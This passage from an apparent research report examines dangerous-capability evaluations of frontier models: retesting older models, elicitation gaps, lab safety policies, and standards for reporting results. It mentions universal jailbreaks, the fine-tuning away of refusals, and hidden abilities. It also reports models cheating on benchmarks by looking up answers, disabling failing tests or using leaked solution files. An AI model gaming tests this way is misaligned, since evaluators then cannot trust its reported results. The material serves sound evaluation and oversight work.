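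Fort accepts that writing exploits may depend more on having a frontier model, but says that defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws. This is a fair point about defence, but it matters less for the decision to restrict the model, since Anthropic was also concerned about what attackers could do with it.

Fort later went further and wrote that Mythos Preview isn't "significantly better in finding zero-days" than other models, including much cheaper ones. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Fort cites a count by researchers at Berkeley in which AISLE leads Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the total number of published flaws. But such counts also depend on how many people search, for how long, and how quickly maintainers publish repairs. In April, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unrepaired, so few could have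 appeared in a public count. Human reviewers haven't checked most of Anthropic's findings, so its own total is also uncertain.

Opus 4.6's two successes are only a lower bound on its ability to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, while Mythos Preview did so without any.

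## Whether released models are tested again

Evaluators usually test a model around the time of its release and then move on to the next one. They reason that if the newest model can't do something dangerous, older and weaker models can't either. They also have little time to retest older models such as GPT-4o. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo, another testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

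### The argument step by step

Let S(m, e) be the score that model m reaches with elicitation e on a test of some dangerous ability, and let T be the score at which that ability becomes a serious concern. The argument for testing only the newest model needs three claims:

- The newer model is at least as able on every relevant task, so S(old, e) ≤ S(new, e) for any elicitation e.
- The testers' elicitation of the newer model, e*, is at least as good as anything people will use on the older one, so S(new, e) ≤ S(new, e*).
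- The newer model's score was safe, so S(new, e*) < T.

It follows that S(old, e) < T, so testers don't have to run the older model. The argument still holds as elicitation improves, provided that testers keep applying the latest techniques to the latest model. If next year's model stays below T with a scaffold invented next year, this year's model would stay below T with that scaffold too.

Under an earlier policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first checked whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. If it wasn't, it needed no further testing.

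### Is the newest model better at everything?

AISI and Semgrep both found that newer models do worse than older ones on some tasks. Some of these results are probably due to chance, since testers often run each task only five or ten times.

These exceptions also matter less than they seem to, because developers' thresholds mostly describe a whole job. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Even if an older model beats its successor on one exercise in five, it is unlikely that only the older model can help with such a project from start to finish. The exceptions matter more for a narrow ability, such as finding one kind of software flaw.

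The newest model isn't always the most capable, because developers release small, cheap models alongside large ones. The argument therefore has to start from the most capable model, whatever its release date. It is also weaker across developers, because a safe result for a Claude model applies to Kimi K2 only if somebody has compared the two.

### Did both models get the same elicitation?

Unequal elicitation is a bigger problem. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two SWE-bench scores over time, one for the strongest model in a simple scaffold and one for the strongest model in the best outside scaffold then available. Historically, the newest model in the simple scaffold scored below the previous generation's best agent. If SWE-bench had measured a dangerous capability, a safe result for the new model in the simple scaffold would have been no evidence that the old model was safe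 in a good one. The gap has narrowed since late 2024, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark is nearly saturated, or scaffold builders haven't caught up with the latest models.

On its hacking tasks, AISI also measured how much two weeks of concentrated work on prompts, tools and agent design improved one leading model's results. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved agent reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. If testers optimise only the newest model this way, part of its lead over older models comes from that work.

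The argument also fails if developers make the opposite mistake and test the newest model weakly. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its policy page that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low (Anthropic, 2026). If e* is a poor effort, someone with a better scaffold could take either model past T even though S(new, e*) < T.

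A good test also goes out of date, because the elicitation e* includes only the techniques testers had at the time, and people can use later techniques on the older model. The safe result therefore has to come from a recent test of the newest model, since a score from the week of its release gradually stops being evidence that any model is safe.

### Weaker safeguards and public weights

The inequalities compare abilities, but harm also depends on whether users can access those abilities. Developers train models to refuse malicious requests and often run separate filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

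Some systems' safeguards have become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Its experts broke the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the newer model's. An attacker who can't get past the newer model's safeguards might therefore achieve more with an older, less able model.

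The difference seems to come mainly from how much effort a developer put into its defences, not from a model's age. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A developer that still serves an old model can put new filters around it without changing the weights, so weak safeguards on an old model are partly the result of a decision not to spend money on them.

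Users of an open-weight model can switch off its filters and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't repair weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. If testers reached a new model only through an API, a safe result for it doesn't cover an older open-weight model, because they never tried the unrestricted fine-tuning that public weights allow. The result would cover the older model much better if the tests included thorough fine-tuning of the new one.

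### Once the newest model crosses the threshold

A low score for the newest model is evidence that older models are also below the threshold T, but a high score leaves open whether they are above or below it. Suppose T is 60 and the newest model scores 70. Its predecessor scored 45 a year ago, with the elicitation techniques available then. If current techniques would add 20 points, the predecessor is also over the threshold and has been on sale for a year. The score of 45 can't rule this out, because it was only a lower bound on what the model can do.

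Testers then have to retest older models with current elicitation, starting with the most recent, until they reach one that stays clearly below T. Apart from the exceptions already described, models older and weaker than that one don't need retesting, because the argument applies to them again.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That commitment doesn't include reassessing Opus 4.5 itself when people learn to get more out of it.

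In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, finding the newest model safe would no longer cover the models released in the months before it.

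How much this matters depends on the danger. A company that automates its own research will normally use its best model, so an older model that crosses the same threshold adds little danger. Retesting matters more for misuse, because an attacker uses the best model they can get, which may well be an old one if the developer restricts the new one. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, AISLE and Vidoc began testing already released models for hacking ability.

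### What AISI tested, and how much

Effort can be unequal even within one study, as in AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview. The table lists the number of attempts and the token limits.

| Test | Models | Attempts | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier capture-the-flag exercises | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 2.5 million |
| Easier capture-the-flag exercises | GPT-5 to Mythos Preview | 5 | 2.5 million |
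| Harder capture-the-flag exercises | Models since August 2025 | 5 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 10 million |
| The Last Ones | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.5 | 15, then 5 | 10 million, then 100 million |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.3-Codex | 10, then 5 | 10 million, then 100 million |
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Mythos Preview | 10 | 100 million |

AISI plots completed steps against tokens used on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, so readers can compare all the models fairly up to 10 million tokens. We don't know how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would perform with more. GPT-4o's early plateau suggests that more tokens alone wouldn't have helped it much, but nobody tried a better scaffold.

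The results for the harder exercises have a similar gap. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025 and that Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time. The results with 50 million tokens start with models from August 2025, so the statement about earlier models describes how they did in tests at the time. Older models might still have solved very little with a larger budget, since newer models gain more from one on these tasks, but the chart has no figure for this.

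Testers do sometimes return to older models and assess them on more equal terms with newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues gave o3 the same budget as nine newer models on hacking exercises, METR recalculated the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4, and Pimpale and colleagues put 17 models in the same simple scaffold. But each of these studies used one standard set-up. In a full retest, testers would also look for the scaffold, budget and further training that suit the old model best. Palisade came closest to this with GPT-4o, though only on school-level exercises and soon after the model's release.

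### Anthropic's six-month rule and its replacement

Anthropic's policy once dealt directly with progress in elicitation. The first version, from September 2023, set a three-month interval for evaluations. Anthropic extended it to six months in October 2024 because the short interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. The last round before the change had finished three days late while staff improved their elicitation.

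Under version 2.2, a model counted as "notably more capable", which triggered a comprehensive assessment, if it met either of two conditions. The first was an improvement on automated tests equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing. The second was that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted this in calendar months because it had no way to measure how much the methods had improved.

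A comprehensive assessment had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources, including scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts, couldn't get seriously useful results out of the model. It also had to use versions of the model without harmlessness training, since refusals could hide an ability. Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month.

Taken literally, the rule covered a model whose weights had not changed. A model that Anthropic assessed in May would have needed another assessment in November because of what people had learned about using it. But the rule required a comparison with the last model to have a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic had fully assessed a stronger model in August, an older model would rarely count as notably more capable than that one, even if people had learned to use the older model better. The rule could therefore lead back to testing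 only the newest model, at least while Anthropic released a new one every few months.

Version 3.0 replaced the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months instead of the six-month trigger. Each report covers all models that Anthropic offers to the public on a date no more than 30 days before publication, and some internal models. For each model, the report must describe the evaluations, their results and the safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

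Each report covers every model still on offer, so older models are included more explicitly than before. But Anthropic doesn't have to run new evaluations. It can meet the requirement by describing a test from the model's release, and it expects to analyse similar models together. Between reports, the main trigger for an extra analysis is the release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. Better elicitation of an old model isn't a trigger by itself.

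The new reports are only required to cover models in public use, so coverage also ends when a model is retired, whereas version 2.2 set conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of retired models, and anyone who stole them could apply all the techniques discovered since the last assessment.

In its section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends almost sixty pages on Mythos 5 and another model called Model 2, and about a page on all other models. That may be reasonable for misalignment, because a weaker model that fewer staff rely on has less opportunity for sabotage. It would be harder to justify for misuse, because an older model's safeguards can be weaker than a newer model's.

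The forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, welcomes the end of some old requirements that were "distorting our safety efforts". A fixed timetable for retesting can do this if staff spend their time on models that are obviously harmless. A rule tied to events would avoid much of that waste. For example, a developer could rerun its key tests on older models whenever a new technique raised the newest model's score by more than a set number of points.

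### Safety margins or regular retesting

A developer can leave a safety margin for later improvements in elicitation, or it can keep testing the model after release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why a step like this is necessary. A company tests for misuse by having a red team play the attackers and try to get dangerous results from a model. A hundred full-time contractors may well be more skilled than all the lone terrorists they stand in for. But no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and training methods after the test has ended.

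Redwood Research proposes dividing time into short periods and treating the situation as fixed within each one. The red team tests the model using everything known at the time, then tests it again when methods have improved. By each repeat, the team has read the same papers as the terrorists, so it stays ahead of them. This works only while the weights are secure on the developer's servers, where the company can still respond by restricting the model.

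The two approaches can be combined. If a model scores M points below the threshold and improvements in elicitation add g points a month, the developer has to retest within M/g months. With a margin of 12 points and gains of 2 points a month, that means within six months.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model if a later test shows that it is dangerous. The safety margin would therefore have to cover everything people will ever learn to do with the model. Nobody can know that in advance, so the developer can only choose a generous margin and make the test before release as demanding as possible. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be dangerous and tested it.

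Nobody knows how large g is. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic later admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions. Version 2.0 of the policy replaced the number with informal estimates of later gains. A sixfold buffer would not have been especially cautious, because many of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed produced more than sixfold gains on particular tests, so a single technique could have used up the whole buffer there.

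In a write-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, two researchers who sign as Eli and Joel tried to extend the survey into a trend over time. Their estimates were very rough, and they mainly concluded that there is too little data to forecast from. To make a forecast, researchers would have to run experiments on tests of dangerous abilities and find out how well different enhancements combine. Eli and Joel also argue that any assessment of publishing a model's weights, or of having them stolen, should account for later enhancements.

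Assessments under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a safety margin in case somebody stole a model, or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, in the months after testing. Anthropic conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate. Regular retesting is more dependable for any model a developer still controls, because it measures capability gains that the developer would otherwise have to guess.

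### Other developers and EU law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for a new assessment when the company significantly changed how it deployed an existing model, for instance by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. This covers changes OpenAI makes itself, but not a better scaffold that someone else publishes. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was closer to Anthropic's old rule. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning and after every sixfold increase in effective compute. In the February 2025 version, the company instead said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly.

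The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, but Article 111(3), as adopted in 2024, gives them until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Qwen2.5 models are all in this group.

Developers withdraw commercial models so quickly that many in the group will be gone before the deadline. The grace period works much like an exemption for those models. But people can keep using a 2024 copy of an open-weight model long after the deadline.

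A Code of Practice sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the Act. Signatories to its 2025 text agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They also agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to think its safety case no longer holds. More tools or a larger computing budget can be such a reason, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

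The fixed timetable requires signatories to provide an update at least every six months, but only for models that are among their most capable on the market, and with some exceptions. Once a successor has overtaken a model, the developer has to act only if it notices a reason to, and it may not notice one because it has probably stopped testing the model.

### Who can run the tests

Outsiders could do some of this work if they had access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where testers send text and read the answers; grey-box access, which covers some of a model's internal workings; and white-box access, which includes fine-tuning and the full internal state. They also count as part of access how much a developer tells the testers about the model and how long it gives them, which ranges from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

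Most outsiders can test an older model only through its commercial service. Charnock and colleagues point out that the service's safeguards can hide the model's real ability, and that usage limits may keep testers from making enough attempts for a reliable result. Prompting alone can also miss abilities that fine-tuning recovers, as the experiments with deliberately hidden abilities showed. Outside testers can therefore show that an old model is more capable than previously known, but will struggle to show that it lacks an ability.

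The Code of Practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. They suggest black-box access with little information for minor updates and for new models that pose low systemic risk, and reserve white-box access for large jumps in ability or for cases where a release decision depends on the result. A developer could assign an old model to the lowest level because it has caused no trouble so far. That would be a poor choice if the model's successor had crossed a threshold, because fine-tuning the old model would then be one of the most informative tests.

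Developers have reasons to be careful with outside testers, who could leak trade secrets or misuse a model without safeguards, and who need staff to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, restricted permissions and on-site document rooms. For a model that competitors have overtaken, the trade secrets are probably worth less, and staff time may be the larger obstacle.

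Charnock and colleagues also want stable access, meaning outsiders can keep using the same model after newer versions replace it. Without it, nobody can repeat an earlier evaluation, and a developer could publish only its best results. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights makes stable access technically possible for retired Claude models, but its policy doesn't require it to reopen them for evaluators.

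METR's review shows that a developer can give an outside evaluator more access when it chooses to. Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The review appeared almost four months after the date it covered. A similar arrangement could include older models, and an evaluator without a release deadline would have more time for elicitation.

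Evaluators can retest open-weight models without arranging access, and these models are the most urgent to retest after a closed model crosses a threshold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, used outside data to estimate that open models trail proprietary ones by four to eight months. If a closed model crossed a threshold in January, open-weight models of similar general ability would arrive between May and September.

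That estimate could be wrong in either direction for any particular danger. A general gap may not hold for hacking, where Kimi K2 found none of the flaws that David and Gervais assigned to it. The gap also compares models as people measured them at the time, and better elicitation or further training could bring an already released open-weight model over the threshold sooner. AISI calls the period in which defenders know about an ability and attackers can't yet use it cheaply the "adaptation buffer". Retesting the best open-weight models as soon as a closed model crosses a threshold would show defenders how much of that period they have left.

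## How elicitation results are reported

In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI asked for one correct answer from a list, while SecureBio's recommended version requires the model to pick out every correct answer, which is harder. The question sets also differed slightly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both models may have reached the highest useful score on the easier version, which would have hidden o3's improvement. OpenAI stated which version it used but did not explain how the choice might affect the result.

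### What a reader needs to know

To interpret a score, a reader has to know which model the testers ran, how they ran it and how they counted successes.

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version and date | The reader credits one version with another's score |
| Scaffold, tools and prompts | A poor set-up looks like a weak model |
| Attempts and token limit | A small budget looks like a weak model |
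| Feedback | The model may have kept guessing until the software accepted an answer |
| Safeguards | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Excluded tasks | Two percentages refer to different sets of tasks |
| Tuning and test tasks | The score may be too high for new tasks |
| Signs of leaked answers | The model may have remembered an answer instead of working it out |

For open-weight models, reporting the exact version may not be enough. Companies that serve the same model can allow different context lengths or store the weights at lower precision to save money, and these differences may not show in the average score. *Best Practice* (2026) therefore advises testers to name the provider and to compare a few early results with the developer's published scores. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and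 the bodies that test AI for them. The advice matters when someone retests an old model years later on different hardware.

A score can also be too high because the model cheated. NIST, the American government's standards institute, counts it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. Some models have searched for a benchmark's answers online, disabled the tests their code was failing, or found a solution file left in the test environment. The final score doesn't reveal this, so testers have to read the logs. NIST warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating, and encourages testers to consider using AI tools to review logs and to describe their review method with the results.

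### What the guidance requires

AISI's July 2025 elicitation checklist describes how to run experiments. Researchers measure a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a small pilot and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. AISI wrote it for its own teams, who also share techniques that failed, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them. Public reports would benefit from listing failed techniques too, because when a model scores low, the record of what testers tried is the main evidence that the model lacks the ability.

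Under METR's elicitation guidelines, testers tune on one set of tasks and score the model on another. As a rough guide, the Network has testers explore two to five tasks by hand, tune on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final scoring. It calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

On a small benchmark, the split leaves few tasks in the final set. Palisade's team used 85 exercises from InterCode-CTF. A final set of 20% to 30% would have contained 17 to 26 of them, each worth 4 to 6 percentage points. The Network adds that the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage. Its document mostly leaves out agents, although many of its practices apply to them, and refers readers elsewhere for advice on scaffolds.

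*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol in which testers register a plan before they collect data and later explain where they departed from it. Medicine adopted a similar rule because drug companies had reasons to hide bad results, and AI developers can likewise choose the benchmarks, comparisons and metrics that make their models look good.

Pre-registration is hard to apply to elicitation because testers find prompts by trial and error and can't list them in advance. But they can still fix the final tasks, the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring rule beforehand. Carro and colleagues intend the plan to be open to revision, as long as the changes are visible. They apply the protocol to six example cases and aim it especially at small and medium-sized teams. Starace similarly published his predictions about scaffolds before collecting data.

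NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, and describes the practices as voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses each practice. The practices include documenting the settings, estimating uncertainty, considering results for individual tasks as well as averages, and qualifying claims. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Network was still citing this first draft in July 2026. That month NIST published another draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026).

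*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives the most detailed rules for the published report. It is a checklist for benchmark results on chemical and biological risks, and each item has a minimum and a standard for full credit. For elicitation, the minimum is to describe the prompts, the sampling method, and any tools, scaffold or fine-tuning. For full credit, a developer also has to describe the fine-tuning data and how it designed the prompts, and give the token or time limits and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

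STREAM also requires developers to say whether the version they tested is the one they released, because they often test a model before it is finished. If the versions differ, developers must include an estimate of the difference in ability to get full credit.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report can earn full credit for describing a poor test. STREAM's summary checklist also doesn't ask for two details behind the main doubts about Palisade's result: whether tuning used separate tasks and whether answers had leaked. *PREP-Eval* and the Network's guidance cover some of this, so a tester would need to combine several guides. *EvalCards* (2025) adds a rule to report results without examples in the prompt separately from results with other prompting strategies, which would help readers of older scores.

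### What audits of published reports found

Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM's 23 criteria. Sixteen criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports for some test, and eight of those were met fully. No report even partly met the other seven, which included a full description of elicitation.

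Individual tests scored much lower than this combined result. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test and 8 of 22 for another. The same count for the best-documented test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. All three developers could therefore have improved their reports by copying what a competitor already did.

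Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, and the results were sent to the companies for comment. Reed and colleagues had chosen some of the most detailed reports available, so other developers probably did worse. But the reports came out before STREAM, so the audit measures what developers did without the checklist. The audit doesn't cover hacking tests. It also doesn't cover any report from 2026, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

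*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, collected about 102,000 public results of all kinds for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

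Some of these settings may be in PDFs that nobody has entered into the shared records. The audit may therefore overstate how much developers leave out, but it still describes what a reader can easily find. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually have no second result for comparison. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

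*Frontier Lag* (2026) audits whether academic papers disclose details such as the reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold and prompting strategy. A paper passes each check by naming what it used, even if the prompt was bad. Readers can therefore learn how the testers tried to elicit an ability, but they still have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

### Scores with and without safeguards

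*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should test each model without its safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and again with them, to measure what a user can get from the public service.

If a developer reports only that its model refused every question about weapons, readers can't tell whether the model has dangerous knowledge. A jailbreak would do little harm if it has none, but if it has a great deal, the refusals are the only protection and the developer shouldn't publish the weights. Readers need the score without safeguards to distinguish the two cases. The difference between the scores can be large. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of biology questions, then scored above the human experts after fine-tuning.

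A score measured without safeguards also has to be reported alongside a test of the safeguards themselves. If the score is high, the decision to sell access depends on how well the safeguards work. If it is low, weak refusals do little harm now, but the developer should improve its safeguards before it releases a stronger model.

In early 2025, few developers reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reviewed six companies and found that only OpenAI, in its report on o1, gave detailed results for both versions. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards, although its customers could fine-tune the model on any data they liked. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not say how often it still refused. Meta published only a one-sentence summary of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 and did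 not make clear which version it had tested. Outside testers mostly had access only to models with safeguards.

A developer can't always produce a version of a model that doesn't refuse but keeps its other abilities. It may have trained the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so there is no earlier version to test. Training the refusals away afterwards can damage other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues mention two chemical and biological tests on which o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without. If the scoring is sound, neither score can exceed what the model is able to do, so the higher one is the better lower bound on its ability.

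The score without safeguards measures what the weights can do, and it remains a valid lower bound as long as anyone has them. The score with safeguards can go out of date, because the developer can add a filter the next month or someone can publish a new jailbreak. A report on an older model should therefore give the date of the score with safeguards. For an open-weight model, only the score without safeguards is very useful for judging misuse, because users can remove the safeguards.

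Bowen and colleagues say that a model with strong refusals and no dangerous abilities is likely to be safe, even if released with open weights. They add that tests give only a lower bound on the risk. This caveat deserves more weight than they give it, because cheap fine-tuning has greatly raised the scores of open-weight models after release.

### A curve instead of one number

A model's score at one token budget is a poor guide to its score at another. AISI's estimate of one model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the budget was 20 times as large, and both estimates were correct for their budgets. A curve of score against tokens shows both results, and lets readers compare an older model with a newer one at the same budget and see whether the older model was still improving when the testers stopped.

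Testers who have already done long runs can calculate the curve from them with little extra work, as McFadyen and colleagues did. STREAM requires reports to state only the limit, and only for full credit.

Long runs cost money, about $10 per attempt on AISI's hacking tasks. A curve also applies to only one scaffold and one kind of feedback, and it doesn't show what happens when testers split the budget into several attempts. A developer with a danger threshold needs a single number to compare with it, but the developer can still publish the curve and state which budget it expects an attacker to have.

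Princeton University's comment gives another objection to single scores. An agent with a 70% success rate may always fail the same 30% of tasks, or it may fail different ones each time. The average is the same, but a user can avoid the tasks it fails only in the first case. The researchers therefore run each task five times and want reports to include the variation for each task. Across 14 models, they found that accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024 while reliability had improved only slightly.

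Someone misusing a model may need it to succeed only once in several attempts, while a business needs it to succeed nearly every time. If testers publish the result of every attempt at every task, readers can calculate both how often the model succeeds at least once and how reliably it succeeds.

### Cost, security and comparability

Testers already know most of the details that belong in a good report, such as the model version, the number of attempts, the token limit and which tasks they left out. They can write these down in a few lines, so the extra work can't explain why so many reports omit them. Removing refusals, testing with larger budgets and setting tasks aside do require time and money, and AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

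Long forms also discourage people from filling them in. Reuel and colleagues note that developers and researchers haven't widely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, so the paper's system extracts what it can from existing records. STREAM has a three-page template and lets developers describe their standard set-up once, then list only the exceptions for each test.

Security is a better reason to leave out details, since a precise account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker. A good scaffold may also be a trade secret. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give such details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that the work was sound. This keeps the details private, but readers have to trust that the body had enough time and access to check.

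The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that developers should publish their elicitation methods or at least show that the methods are good. A developer with a secret scaffold could show this by also running the model in a well-known public scaffold and reporting both scores. If the secret scaffold does worse, readers know that the elicitation was poor.

One objection to giving every model the prompt and scaffold that suit it best is that a difference between two scores may then come from the testers' skill. The Network says testers should always score all models by the same rules, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on the question. They have to hold the prompt fixed to find out whether it works better for one model than another, but adapt it to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about its ability.

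A report on an older model should ideally give its score in a standard set-up, the best score the testers could get, and the effort they spent on each model. The standard score allows comparison with other models, and the elicitation gap is at least the difference between the two scores. Pimpale and colleagues give two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33% in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. A reader who saw only one of them would miss a difference of about 29 percentage points.

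### METR's changing time horizons

A published score can change even if nobody finds a better way to use the model. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 289 minutes. In January 2026, METR switched to a new set of tasks and new test software, and the estimate rose to 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected the calculation, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would be 256 minutes, below the first estimate.

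To find a horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. The horizon is therefore a property of the fitted curve, and it depends on which tasks are in the set and on how METR does the fitting. Recent models succeed at most short tasks, so the position of the halfway point depends heavily on the smaller number of long ones.

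METR calls the January estimates Time Horizon 1.1 so that readers can tell them from estimates on the first set of tasks. The version number matters for comparing old and new models, because the change of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Dividing GPT-5's horizon on the second set by GPT-4's on the first gives a ratio 55% larger than using the first set for both models, and 35% or 57% smaller than using the second set for both, depending on the version of GPT-4.

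The January table and the corrected March values are both labelled 1.1, so readers also need the date to tell them apart. The Network recommends three-part version numbers, in which the first part changes with the design, the second with additions and adjustments, and the third with corrected errors. Under that system, the March values could have been labelled 1.1.1.

### GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF as a full entry

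Turtayev and colleagues reported that their agent solved 95% of the exercises, but o1-preview wrote the plans in that version. The entry below describes the version that used only GPT-4o.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, August 2024 version, for both plans and commands |
| Published | December 2024 |
| Result | 79 of 85 exercises (93%) solved at least once in five attempts |
| Margin of error | Not given; about 85% to 97%, calculated from the counts |
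| One attempt, same set-up | Not given |
| Comparison | Basic scaffold: 26 solved in one attempt, 43 in ten |
| Scaffold | ReAct&Plan, with one planning step before the twelfth turn, full history and structured output |
| Tools | Command line with added packages, no interactive programs |
| Limits | 30 turns per attempt, 5 minutes per command, 3,500 characters per output |
| Feedback | The software reports whether a flag is right |
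| Safeguards | OpenAI's usual ones; the counts don't separate refusals from other failures |
| Excluded tasks | 15 of 100: 12 needed lost internet resources, 2 needed images, 1 had an outdated flag |
| Tuning and test tasks | The same 85 exercises |
| Leaked answers | The agent produced 9 flags without solving anything; without those exercises, at least 70 of 76 |

The margin of error treats the 85 exercises as a random sample of similar ones. It doesn't account for the advantage from tuning the agent on the same exercises, so the true figure for new exercises could well be lower than 85%.

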